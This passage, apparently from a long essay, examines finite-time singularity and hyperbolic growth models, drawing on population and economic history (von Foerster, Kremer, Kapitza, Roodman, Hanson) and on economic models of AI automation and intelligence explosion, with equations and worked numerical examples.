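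Another problem with the argument is that physical limits also rule out endless exponential growth of anything that needs physical resources. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years becomes about $10^{86}$ times as large. Settling other star systems wouldn't make this possible, since, as Sandberg notes, the volume of space that anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth passes Hakenes and Irmen's test only because it doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

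Sandberg replies that a blow-up curve can describe the present well and later stop applying. Similarly, physicists treat the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity as signs of where those theories stop applying. Sandberg thinks we should judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette go further and take a singularity in a well-fitting model as a sign that an abrupt change of regime is coming. Their example is Euler's disk, a coin that spins on a table until it settles. In the ideal equations, the coin makes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. A real coin speeds up in the same way until friction with the air and the table becomes dominant and stops it abruptly. The ideal equations therefore fail at the last moment, but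 they describe the acceleration correctly and predict roughly when it ends.

They think that friction and the finite size of the Earth have rounded off the population curve in the same way. The population growth rate peaked around 1970, about 80 years before the blow-up date they had fitted, and they take this slowdown as a sign that the transition has begun. They stress that 80 years is only 4% of the period they studied, but a hyperbola goes through infinitely many doublings in that last 4%. Their reading is also hard to refute because it fits both further acceleration, as the approach to the singularity, and a slowdown, as its rounding.

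### When the model stops holding

The reply leaves open when the equation will fail, and in a blow-up the timing greatly affects the level reached. The $r = 2$ hyperbola from the worked example, which becomes infinite in year 10, reaches 10 a year before that date and 3,650 the day before. So two people can agree that the model will fail "shortly before year 10" and still differ by a factor of hundreds on how high it will go. With an exponential growing at 10% a year, stopping a year earlier or later changes the final level by only about 10%.

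Ord expects hyperbolic models to stop fitting at an earlier date than exponential ones would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability. A hyperbola that fits for only a few years may cover many orders of magnitude, and he would count that as a success for the model.

It is also unclear what comes next. Sandberg describes a model by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues in which larger cities produce more wealth per person, so their growth heads for a singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run short before then. Growth then reverses and the city eventually collapses, unless an innovation loosens the constraint and starts a new cycle. The larger the city, the sooner it needs the next innovation. A city that always found one in time would go through shorter and shorter cycles and again head for a singularity.

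### How each limit bends the curve

A ceiling is the most familiar limit. To put one at level $K$, multiply the growth rule by a factor that falls to zero as $A$ approaches $K$. For the hyperbola above, this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.1\,A^2\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

While $A$ is far below $K$, the factor is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola, but it flattens as $A$ approaches $K$. Applying the same factor to exponential growth gives the *logistic* curve, the standard S-shaped curve in biology.

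Two other limits restrict how fast $A$ can grow. A maximum slope caps the amount $A$ gains per year, so the curve becomes a straight line once it reaches the cap. A maximum growth rate caps the percentage gain per year, so the curve becomes an exponential. The table shows the same hyperbola under each limit. The maximum slope is 10 units a year and the maximum growth rate is 100% a year, compounded continuously. On this hyperbola, both limits take effect in year 9.

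| Limit | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 20 | Later shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | infinite | – | – | – |
| Ceiling at 1,000 | 9.8 | 184 | 1,000 | 1,000 | flat |
| Maximum slope | 10 | 20 | 30 | 120 | straight line |
| Maximum growth rate | 10 | 27 | 74 | about 600,000 | exponential |

All these curves are nearly the same until year 9. By year 20, the limited ones differ by a factor of up to 5,000.

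A limit can keep a curve finite but still leave it steep. The curve with the ceiling rises from 100 to 900 in about seven weeks. A logistic curve with the same ceiling that also starts at 1 and initially grows about 10% a year takes 44 years to cover the same range.

Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. But he warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would stop only at perfect rationality, because progress could stop well below that. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly, and training data may lack whole kinds of information. The first AI system in the chain may also have flaws that stall the process early. Different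 explosions could end at different levels.

Physical limits on knowledge are so remote that they hardly constrain its growth. Sandberg gives the maximum information that a one-kilogram system one metre in size can store as about $10^{43}$ bits, which rules out infinite knowledge but still lets knowledge increase enormously. He also considers a closer limit, in which there are only finitely many useful facts about nature. Each new fact is then harder to find than the last, and knowledge follows a logistic curve.

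### Benford's resistive term

In a comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term" (quoted in full in Michael Nielsen's *Singularity*, 1998). A resistive term in physics represents something like friction, which opposes motion. Benford gave no equation. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead of everyone else.

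As mathematics, his claim holds only for a strong enough resistance. Suppose the resistance is proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.1\,A^2 - cA$$

With $c = 0.05$ and a start of 1, the curve still becomes infinite, in about year 13.9 instead of year 10. With $c = 0.1$ it stays at 1, and with any higher value it shrinks. No value of $c$ turns this blow-up into a ramp. Upkeep in the city model is a resistance of this kind, and that model still has a singularity. Even a resistance of $0.05A^2$ only delays the blow-up to year 20. To turn the blow-up into a ramp, a resistance that is a power of $A$ has to be a higher power than the feedback. Subtracting $0.0001A^3$, for example, gives exactly the curve with a ceiling at 1,000.

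Vinge agreed that his version of the Singularity did not imply that anything would become infinite. But he wondered what form the resistance would take, and he suspected that some supposedly immutable barriers were misconceptions. His question is a fair one for Benford. Some resistance always exists, but Benford's argument holds only if the resistance grows faster than the feedback.

### A floor under the generation time

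Ord considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely cause of a maximum growth rate. Solomonoff's model of computing speed, with doubling periods of 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, illustrates how this works.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year. The first four doublings still end at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The fifth takes another quarter of a year and ends at year 4, when capability is 32 times its starting level. In the original model, capability is infinite at that point. With the floor, it keeps doubling four times a year and never becomes infinite, reaching 512 times its starting level at year 5 and 8,192 times at year 6.

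Lowering the floor affects capability at year 4 much less than it affects growth afterwards. If doublings could get as short as 1/64 of a year (just under six days), capability at year 4 would be 512 times the starting level instead of 32. But in each later year it would grow by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{19}$ instead of 16.

Growth settles into an exponential here because each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor. If each round added only a fixed amount, the floor would lead to a straight line. Ord adds a ceiling to the case with a fixed factor, and the result is an intelligence explosion in four phases:

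1. *Human-speed exponential.* People do all the research, and capability grows at a steady rate.
2. *Acceleration.* AI does more and more of the research, each round gets shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
3. *Machine-speed exponential.* Rounds cannot get any shorter, so the growth rate is constant again but much higher.
4. *Plateau.* Capability approaches its ceiling and the curve flattens.

Some invented numbers show how the phases fit together. Suppose each round raises capability by half and takes one year while people do the research. Once AI takes over, each round takes 10% less time than the one before, which is Ord's example of a clean decline. Without a floor on the length of a round, capability would become infinite ten years into this second phase. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after 24 rounds and about 9.2 years, with capability at about 17,000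 times its level at the start of the phase. In the third phase, twelve rounds fit into each year and capability grows about 130-fold annually. If the ceiling is a billion times the level where the acceleration began, the third phase lasts a little over two years.

A blow-up model would fit those 9.2 years well and explain why growth was speeding up. Its forecast for the tenth year would be wrong, because the model leaves out the floor.

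The weak point of this picture is its assumption of a fixed gain per round. If improvements get harder to find as capability rises, each round may yield less, and the steady third phase might not appear. Ord allows for other patterns of gain and expects they could also produce distinct phases, provided the generation time reaches its floor before capability reaches its ceiling.

### Kapitza's population equation

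The physicist Sergei Kapitza turned a hyperbola into an S-curve by adding a single constant. He began with the hyperbolic law for world population, $N = C/(T_1 - T)$, where $T$ is the date, $T_1$ is the date of the blow-up and $C$ is a constant. Under this law, population grows at the speed $C/(T_1-T)^2$, which becomes infinite at $T_1$ because the denominator falls to zero. He added the square of a time $\tau$ to the denominator so that it never does:

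$$\frac{dN}{dT} = \frac{C}{(T_1-T)^2 + \tau^2}$$

Adding up the growth from the distant past onwards gives the population itself:

$$N(T) = \frac{C}{\tau}\,\operatorname{arccot}\!\left(\frac{T_1-T}{\tau}\right)$$

Arccot, the inverse of the cotangent, rises smoothly from 0 to $\pi$ as the date passes from long before $T_1$ to long after it, so population levels off at $\pi C/\tau$. Centuries before $T_1$, the added constant barely changes the curve from the old hyperbola.

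Kapitza thought the hyperbolic law failed because it left out the length of a human life. With a blow-up in 2025, the population would have had to double in less than a year by 2024, which is faster than humans can reproduce. The constant $\tau$ represents this biological timescale. In his view, the limit is internal to population growth and would apply even with unlimited resources.

His preferred constants in the mid-1990s were $C = 186$ billion, $T_1 = 2007$ and $\tau = 42$ years. With these, the growth rate peaks at 1.7% a year in 1989, and the yearly increase peaks in 2007 at about 105 million people. Population triples from about 3.5 billion in 1965 to 10.4 billion in 2049 and eventually levels off at about 14 billion. The rise is very steep on the scale of two thousand years of history, but the population stays finite throughout.

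The same equation can also give the speed of growth in terms of population instead of the date:

$$\frac{dN}{dT} = \frac{C}{\tau^2}\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{N\tau}{C}\right)$$

For small $N$ the growth rate is nearly $N^2/C$, the feedback that produces the hyperbola. The rate peaks when $N$ is half its final level and then falls to zero, so the formula limits both the population's size and its growth rate. His biological argument supports only the limit on growth rate, which by itself would let the population keep rising linearly by 105 million a year. The symmetrical slowdown after 2007 therefore comes from his choice of formula.

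### Locating a ceiling in advance

The final population level in Kapitza's equation was quite uncertain, even though the curve fit the data well. *A mathematical model for global population growth* (Kapitza, 1992) put it at 15 billion. Kapitza later compared versions with different constants. Six of them gave a 1990 population of between 5.1 and 5.3 billion, close to the United Nations figure of 5.3 billion, but their final levels ranged from 10 to 25 billion.

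The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that apparent exponentials in nature and society are the early parts of S-curves. In logistic growth, the speed is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. The growth that remains hardly changes at first, so early growth looks exponential. When a process has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher than the S-curve by $p/(1-p)$. The gap is about 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% at the halfway point. Modis thinks nobody could still confuse the two curves once the gap reaches 15%, when the ceiling is about seven times the current level.

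This gives a minimum distance to the ceiling but no maximum. A trend that still looks exponential has probably not reached 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least seven times the current level, but it could be seven million times. To get a maximum, Modis argues that a process below about a tenth of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society. He supports this with American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population. For each he picks a date that could pass for the "knee" of an exponential, and finds the process at 7 to 13% of its ceiling. At most a 14-fold increase would then remain.

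His evidence for the maximum is weak. As he acknowledges, an exponential has no knee, so where to place one is a matter of judgement. He also measured each knee against a ceiling he had already estimated, which an observer in the middle of the process does not have. In the oil data from 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits about as well as an S-curve, so those records were not enough to show that a ceiling existed. The two curves separate only at about 20% of the ceiling.

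The other examples have similar problems. In 1995 Gordon Moore expected five more generations of chips. At one doubling every two years, they would have been over by 2005, but Moore still expected three more when Modis was writing. Modis also forecast that, outside the United States and the European Union, the share of internet users would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He did not regard that ceiling as final, since he added that the number of users in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor. Well over half of the world's people are now online.

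Kurzweil accepts that exponentials turn into S-curves but expects this to happen only after the Singularity. He also argues that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over and starts a new S-curve. Modis replies that the whole chain of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. That may be true, but the ceiling of the larger curve is even harder to see. Sandberg cites a 1975 study by François Meyer and Jacques Vallee, which found that growth in fields such as power and manufacturing had been faster than exponential, probably hyperbolic, even though it consisted of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. Technology as a whole can therefore follow a blow-up curve for a long time even if every individual technology has a ceiling.

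A blow-up also gives much less warning of its ceiling than an exponential does. In both earlier examples with a ceiling at 1,000, growth is already 10% slower when the curve reaches 100 than it would be without the ceiling. A careful observer might notice the slowdown at about that point. From there, the logistic curve takes 22 years to reach half its ceiling, while the bent hyperbola takes 37 days.

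## What population and economic history show

For centuries, world population followed a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the fit was close enough that people calculated the date. Population stopped following the curve in the second half of the twentieth century. World output followed a similar curve, and researchers still disagree about whether it has stopped doing so.

### The doomsday equation

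Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a difference between people and fruit flies. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete with one another, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise. People communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The three researchers, who worked in an electrical engineering department, let the growth rate of the population $N$ rise with a power of $N$:

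$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1/k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0-t)^k}$$

This is the power-law equation with a feedback exponent $r$ of $1 + 1/k$.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit had $K$ = 179 billion, $k$ = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a blow-up at $t_0$ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. So $r$ was about 2.01, and a population twice as large had about twice the percentage growth rate. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%.

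The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 is a Friday. The exact day was evidently a joke, since the uncertainty was five and a half years. But they had some reason to trust the curve. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The formula held up well for three decades. It gives 5.1 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the predicted level in 1994. By October 1999 it had fallen below, at 6 billion against a predicted 6.8 billion. The formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026 and 1.7 trillion for early October, five weeks before the predicted doomsday. The United Nations puts the real number at about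 8.3 billion, which the formula predicted for 2004.

The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, but population stayed above the predicted curve for about another 25 years. Someone who checked the prediction only against population size would have learned very late that it had failed.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered no economic reason why larger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two assumptions.

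The first is that more people have more ideas. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so an invention costs the same whether a thousand people benefit or a million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. With $A$ for the level of technology, $p$ for population and $g$ for research productivity per person, the growth rate of technology is

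$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,p$$

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: better technology leads to more people, not richer ones. Output is $A p^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then $A p^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as the land gets more crowded. If it rises above some constant level $\bar y$, the population grows until it is back at $\bar y$. Population therefore always settles at

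$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ at two thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement supports about 3% more people.

Population thus grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, and technology grows at the rate $gp$. Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p^2$$

This is the hyperbola with $r = 2$. If technology instead improved at a fixed rate regardless of population size, the same Malthusian assumption would give exponential growth.

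The economist Charles Jones objected that nothing guarantees such strong returns to existing technology. Kremer therefore also considered $dA/dt = g\,p^{\psi}A^{\phi}$, where $\psi$ and $\phi$ measure how strongly research output depends on population and on existing technology. The feedback exponent for population becomes

$$r = 1 + \psi - (1-\alpha)(1-\phi)$$

Suppose that existing technology does nothing to help research, so that $\phi = 0$, and that $\psi = 1$. Then $r$ is $1 + \alpha$, or about 1.67, and population still blows up. Ideas don't have to become easier to find, as long as having more of them keeps increasing the number of people who look for them.

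### What the million-year record shows

Kremer tested the prediction on a table that starts with 125,000 early humans in 1,000,000 BC. These are some of its figures, averaged over long periods:

| Period | People at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.00035% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million | 0.037% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 million | 0.073% |
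| 1600 to 1900 | 545 million | 0.36% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960s | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980s | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Across the 37 periods in the full table, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra population growth per year. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Starting from the 1960 population, this slope implies that population would become infinite in 2023.

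Kremer also tested the mechanism without relying on estimates of ancient populations. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's despite its better land, and its people lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the four surviving regions had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking technologically in order of size by luck.

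This supports the link between population and technology, although the regions also differed in many ways besides size. It is weaker evidence about the exact shape of growth. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

### Why population left the curve

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to the level technology can support. His fuller version limits how fast population can grow, which eventually ends the hyperbola. As technology improves faster and faster, births can no longer keep up, and income per person rises. In poor societies, higher income means that more children survive. In richer ones, parents' time is worth more and they spend longer educating each child, so they have fewer children. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, which demographers call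 the *demographic transition*.

This limit comes from the acceleration itself rather than from a shortage of food or space, because fast technological progress makes people rich enough to want smaller families. The limit in Kapitza's equation is also internal to the growth process, but it depends on the length of a human life.

Technology can keep accelerating after population growth settles at a constant rate. If $\phi$ is below 1, technology settles into exponential growth too. If $\phi$ is exactly 1, the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to population, so technology grows double-exponentially but is still finite at every date.

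In 1993 the break was not yet obvious in the statistics. When Kremer adjusted for the unequal lengths of his periods, he found little evidence of a change in 1970, though an unadjusted test suggested one in 1960. He still thought the recent slowdown differed from earlier ones, because it was caused by rising income rather than war or plague. He was right. His fitted line implies population growth of more than 4% a year at today's 8.3 billion people, but by 2020 the actual rate had fallen to about half its 1968 peak.

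### Later dates, and random shocks

Later studies gave more distant blow-up dates. Johansen and Sornette fitted population from year 0 to 1998 with an ordinary power law and got 2078. They then added waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, which moved the date to 2056, with a second solution at 2079. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, they settled on 2052 ± 10 after repeating the fit with a few data points added or removed. A more elaborate version of the model, fitted to the Dow Jones share index from 1790 onward, gave 2053.

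The ten-year margin is too narrow because it accounts for small changes to the data but not for the choice of formula, which alone moved the date by 22 years. The match with the Dow Jones is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the fits to that index were discarded for having implausible constants.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used world output, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

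Roodman's main addition was randomness. In the earlier fits, history follows a fixed curve, and a plague is only a data point below it. His equation keeps the feedback from the economy's size to its growth but adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague leaves a smaller economy that innovates less and grows more slowly afterwards. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of his simulated histories and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in others.

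In simulations that start in 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity is 1 in $10^{69}$, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible without making it inevitable. The median date for reaching it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for future shocks and errors in estimating the constants, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

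Roodman's own test suggests that his model does not fully fit the historical data. He fitted the model to the data before a given date, simulated the following period many times, and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated results. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the range of those results. But the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four latest, from 1990 onwards, were all low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history had implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

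The simple hyperbola that he draws through the same data overstates recent growth, an error that can be hard to see at the end of a graph covering twelve thousand years. The curve gives world output of $500 trillion for 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion for the start of 2046. Working back from those values gives about $79 trillion for 2019, which is close to the true figure, but a growth rate of 6.4% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year.

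Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that consumes much of its output and invests the rest in labour, capital, skills and technology. Each input grows from 1 to 2 to 6, while output grows from 1 to 4 to 36. The inputs follow the same rule as Ord's sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, and Roodman also notes that they never reach infinity in a finite number of steps. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up, output explodes and then collapses. He reads the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shrink rapidly as well as grow rapidly.

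### A staircase of exponentials

The economist Robin Hanson fitted much the same history with curves that have no singularity. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides the past two million years into three *growth modes*, or periods of roughly exponential growth, which are hunting, farming and industry. Farming and industry each grew about a hundred times as fast as the mode before.

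In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimates that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast as the farming economy did. In his model, the change from farming to industry is still incomplete, and the doubling time is falling towards 6 years. The hunting figure in the table comes from Kremer's population data, in which the population doubled five times between 1,000,000 BC and 10,000 BC.

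| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 200,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 220 times as fast |
| Industry, so far | about 15 years | 60 times as fast |
| Industry, once complete | about 6 years | 150 times as fast |

A series like this can closely imitate a hyperbola. Suppose that each mode multiplies output by $F$ before giving way to one that grows $J$ times as fast. From one mode to the next, the growth rate then rises as a power of output, just as in the power-law equation. The matching feedback exponent is

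$$r = 1 + \frac{\ln J}{\ln F}$$

Hanson says each mode multiplied output by a few hundred. With $F = 300$ and $J = 100$, $r$ is about 1.8. He also plotted output against the time left until 2050 on log-log axes. Johansen and Sornette describe the result as a reasonably straight line with ripples at the transitions. The staircase and the hyperbola differ mainly in those ripples.

They also differ in what they imply for the future. If industry is the last mode, growth remains exponential. If new modes keep arriving, the outcome depends on the size of the jumps between them. The writer J. Storrs Hall pointed out that growth blows up if the jump factor stays constant, but not if it declines. With a constant factor of 100, a mode that lasts 200 years is followed by one that lasts 2 years, then one that lasts about a week. Infinitely many modes would follow within about two years of the end of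 the 200-year mode.

The second half of Hall's point holds only if the jump factors fall towards 1 quickly enough. If they fall from 220 to 150 and then level off at 10, the modes still fit into a finite time and growth blows up. Factors of 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on fall quickly enough. They make the $n$th mode $n$ times as fast as the first, so the modes never fit into a finite time, as with Moravec's series of machines.

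History contains only two jumps, and the size of the second depends on whether industry has finished speeding up. This is too little evidence to distinguish constant factors from declining ones. Hanson draws only the weak conclusion that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives a doubling time of a month or less and has the change take place within five years.

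The two accounts differ on whether growth accelerated *within* the farming era. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.07% a year in the fourth millennium BC and by 0.04% in the first millennium AD, although it was about 24 times as large at the start of the later period. With $r = 2$, the growth rate should have been about 24 times as high. The lack of acceleration favours Hanson, if the figures for the ancient world are roughly right.

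### How much the ancient figures can bear

The evidence for a pause in the acceleration of population growth depends on which figure one accepts for the population two thousand years ago. Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of about 300 million, Kremer's table has 170 million, and the doomsday curve passes through 95 million. Combined with Kremer's figure for the year 1000, the highest number implies that population shrank over the first millennium, while the lowest implies growth of 0.10% a year, faster than in the fourth millennium BC.

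One of Ben Garfinkel's central objections to the hyperbolic reading in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* is that the ancient data are weak. In the comments, someone who had built a hyperbolic model agreed that the data are very bad, and wondered whether advanced mathematics gives more insight into them than a verbal argument. The commenter added that a curve can't be tested unless the model also specifies how far and in what way history may stray from it, because otherwise any curve fits.

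The data sets are also less independent than they look. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500. Bradford De Long estimated world output by combining Kremer's population series with Maddison's incomes. For the years before the modern income figures, he used a formula that infers income from population growth (Hanson 2000). His output estimates before the nineteenth century are therefore largely derived from the population series, so finding that a curve fits both adds little evidence beyond finding that it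 fits one.

The figures for the hunting era are even less reliable. Researchers often estimate them by multiplying the area humans inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers, so growth in these figures may reflect only the spread of people to new continents.

Kremer replies that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the following growth look too fast. He adds that McEvedy and Jones believed population levelled off between great inventions, so they had no reason to invent a steady acceleration. Three other data sets give similar results. Growth in the Stone Age was also certainly tiny compared with today, however uncertain the figures are.

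These replies show that growth sped up, but not that it followed a single hyperbola. Kremer's fit measures errors in percentage points of growth, so recent centuries, when growth was fast, dominate it. Applied to his 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the fitted slope gives only 5 million by AD 1, instead of 170 million. Kremer ran into the same problem when he set the model to match the Old World in 1500, which required a slope more than six times as steep. Research productivity may have changed over time, or he may have fitted one line to several different growth modes, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

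### The slowdown since the 1970s

The data for recent decades are reliable, and they fit the hyperbola badly. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time since AD 0. The first eight doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. On average, each took a little over half as long as the one before. If that had continued, all the remaining doublings would have taken about 18 years in total, and output would have become infinite around 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

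Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, so this one might be a pause lasting about a century. This is possible, since his simulations contain long pauses. But a pause is a weaker explanation for the steady growth of the richest economies. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, by Kremer's figures, and industrial countries have since kept a fairly stable rate for over a century. World totals make recent growth look faster because countries such as China have been catching up with technology that already existed.

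The demographic transition explains both why growth accelerated earlier and why it later became steady. Kremer's loop depends on extra output producing extra people, who then produce extra ideas. Once richer parents have fewer children, extra output no longer produces extra people, and growth can settle into an exponential. If this explanation is right, growth will not accelerate again unless something restores the loop. In growth models with AI labour, machines restore it by taking the place of the missing people.

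The record rules out a single exponential. Output in Roodman's series grew 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, an average doubling time of nearly 800 years, but the last doubling took only 19 years. The record also rules out the population hyperbolas that blow up in the 2020s. It can't rule out a ramp, since for any blow-up curve there are finite curves that match it up to the present and bend afterwards. A blow-up in output remains possible too, but growth would first have to start accelerating again.

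## Economic models of full and partial automation

If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, companies could turn extra output into extra labour, and the old feedback would return. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models how an economy would then grow. It treats AI as the latest step in automation that began at least 200 years ago.

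Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. A *Type I* explosion is a super-exponential ramp, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. A *Type II* explosion is a blow-up, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek use the same terms in their survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, which covers possible effects of AI ranging from negative growth to a Type II explosion.

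### Automating the production of goods

Start with an economy that still needs people. Output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, capital $K$ (machines, buildings and computers) and labour $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{a}L^{1-a}$$

The exponent $a$ is the share of production tasks that machines do. People save a fixed share $s$ of output and invest it in new capital, while a share $\delta$ of the old capital wears out each year:

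$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

As long as $a$ is below 1, each additional machine per worker adds less than the last, so investment alone can't keep the economy growing. If technology, $A$, improves at a constant rate $g$, output per worker ends up growing at $g/(1-a)$. With $g$ at 1% a year, that is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 10% when they do 90%. More automation makes growth faster, but it is still exponential.

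Now let machines do every task, so that $a = 1$. Labour drops out and output is simply $Y = AK$. Twice as much capital now gives twice as much output, and the growth rate of output is

$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

Since $A$ grows exponentially, the growth rate of output climbs without bound. Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, $A$ starts at 0.4 and $g$ is 1% a year. Output grows by 4% a year at first, by 12% after 69 years, by 28% after 139 years and by 60% after 208 years. This is double-exponential growth, so output never becomes infinite and the explosion is Type I.

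### Automating the production of ideas

In that model, technology improves at the same pace however rich the economy gets. The second model removes this assumption. People make all the goods, so $Y = AL$ with a constant $L$, but machines do all the research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = K A^{\phi}$$

As in Kremer's model, the exponent $\phi$ is positive if old ideas help research and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. Capital still comes from saved output, so if it doesn't wear out, it increases by $sLA$ per unit of time.

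More capital ($K$) speeds up research, better technology ($A$) raises output, and part of that output becomes more capital. Aghion and colleagues show that if $\phi$ is positive, this loop makes $A$ infinite at a finite date. To explain why, they replace $K$ with $A$, which gives $dA/dt = A^{1+\phi}$, the power-law equation with $r = 1 + \phi$.

The feedback in the full model is weaker. Dividing the equation for $A$ by the one for $K$ gives

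$$A^{1-\phi}\,dA = \frac{K\,dK}{sL}$$

Integrating both sides shows that $K$ eventually becomes proportional to $A^{1-\phi/2}$. The rate of technological improvement is then proportional to $A^{1+\phi/2}$, so the feedback exponent is $r = 1 + \phi/2$, which is still above 1 for any positive $\phi$. Growth is exponential if $\phi$ is zero and slower than exponential if $\phi$ is negative.

So the economy moves from Type I to Type II when technology depends on output. If machines make goods as well as ideas, even a negative $\phi$ doesn't prevent the blow-up. With $Y = AK$, the same division shows that $K$ grows in proportion to $A^{2-\phi}$, which makes $dA/dt$ proportional to $A^2$ for any $\phi$ below 2. Ideas may get much harder to find, but the number of machines doing research grows fast enough to compensate.

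A blow-up doesn't require machines to do everything, either. Suppose that they do a share $a$ of production tasks and a share $b$ of research tasks, with fixed numbers of workers and researchers doing the rest. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

$$\frac{b}{(1-a)(1-\phi)} > 1$$

With $\phi = \tfrac12$, automating half the tasks in both production and research is enough for a singularity. With $\phi = -2$, which fits estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find in the United States, machines must do more than three quarters of the tasks in each. Aghion and colleagues' published proof of this condition has an error in its last step, which Philip Trammell found and corrected.

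### AI as labour that people can build

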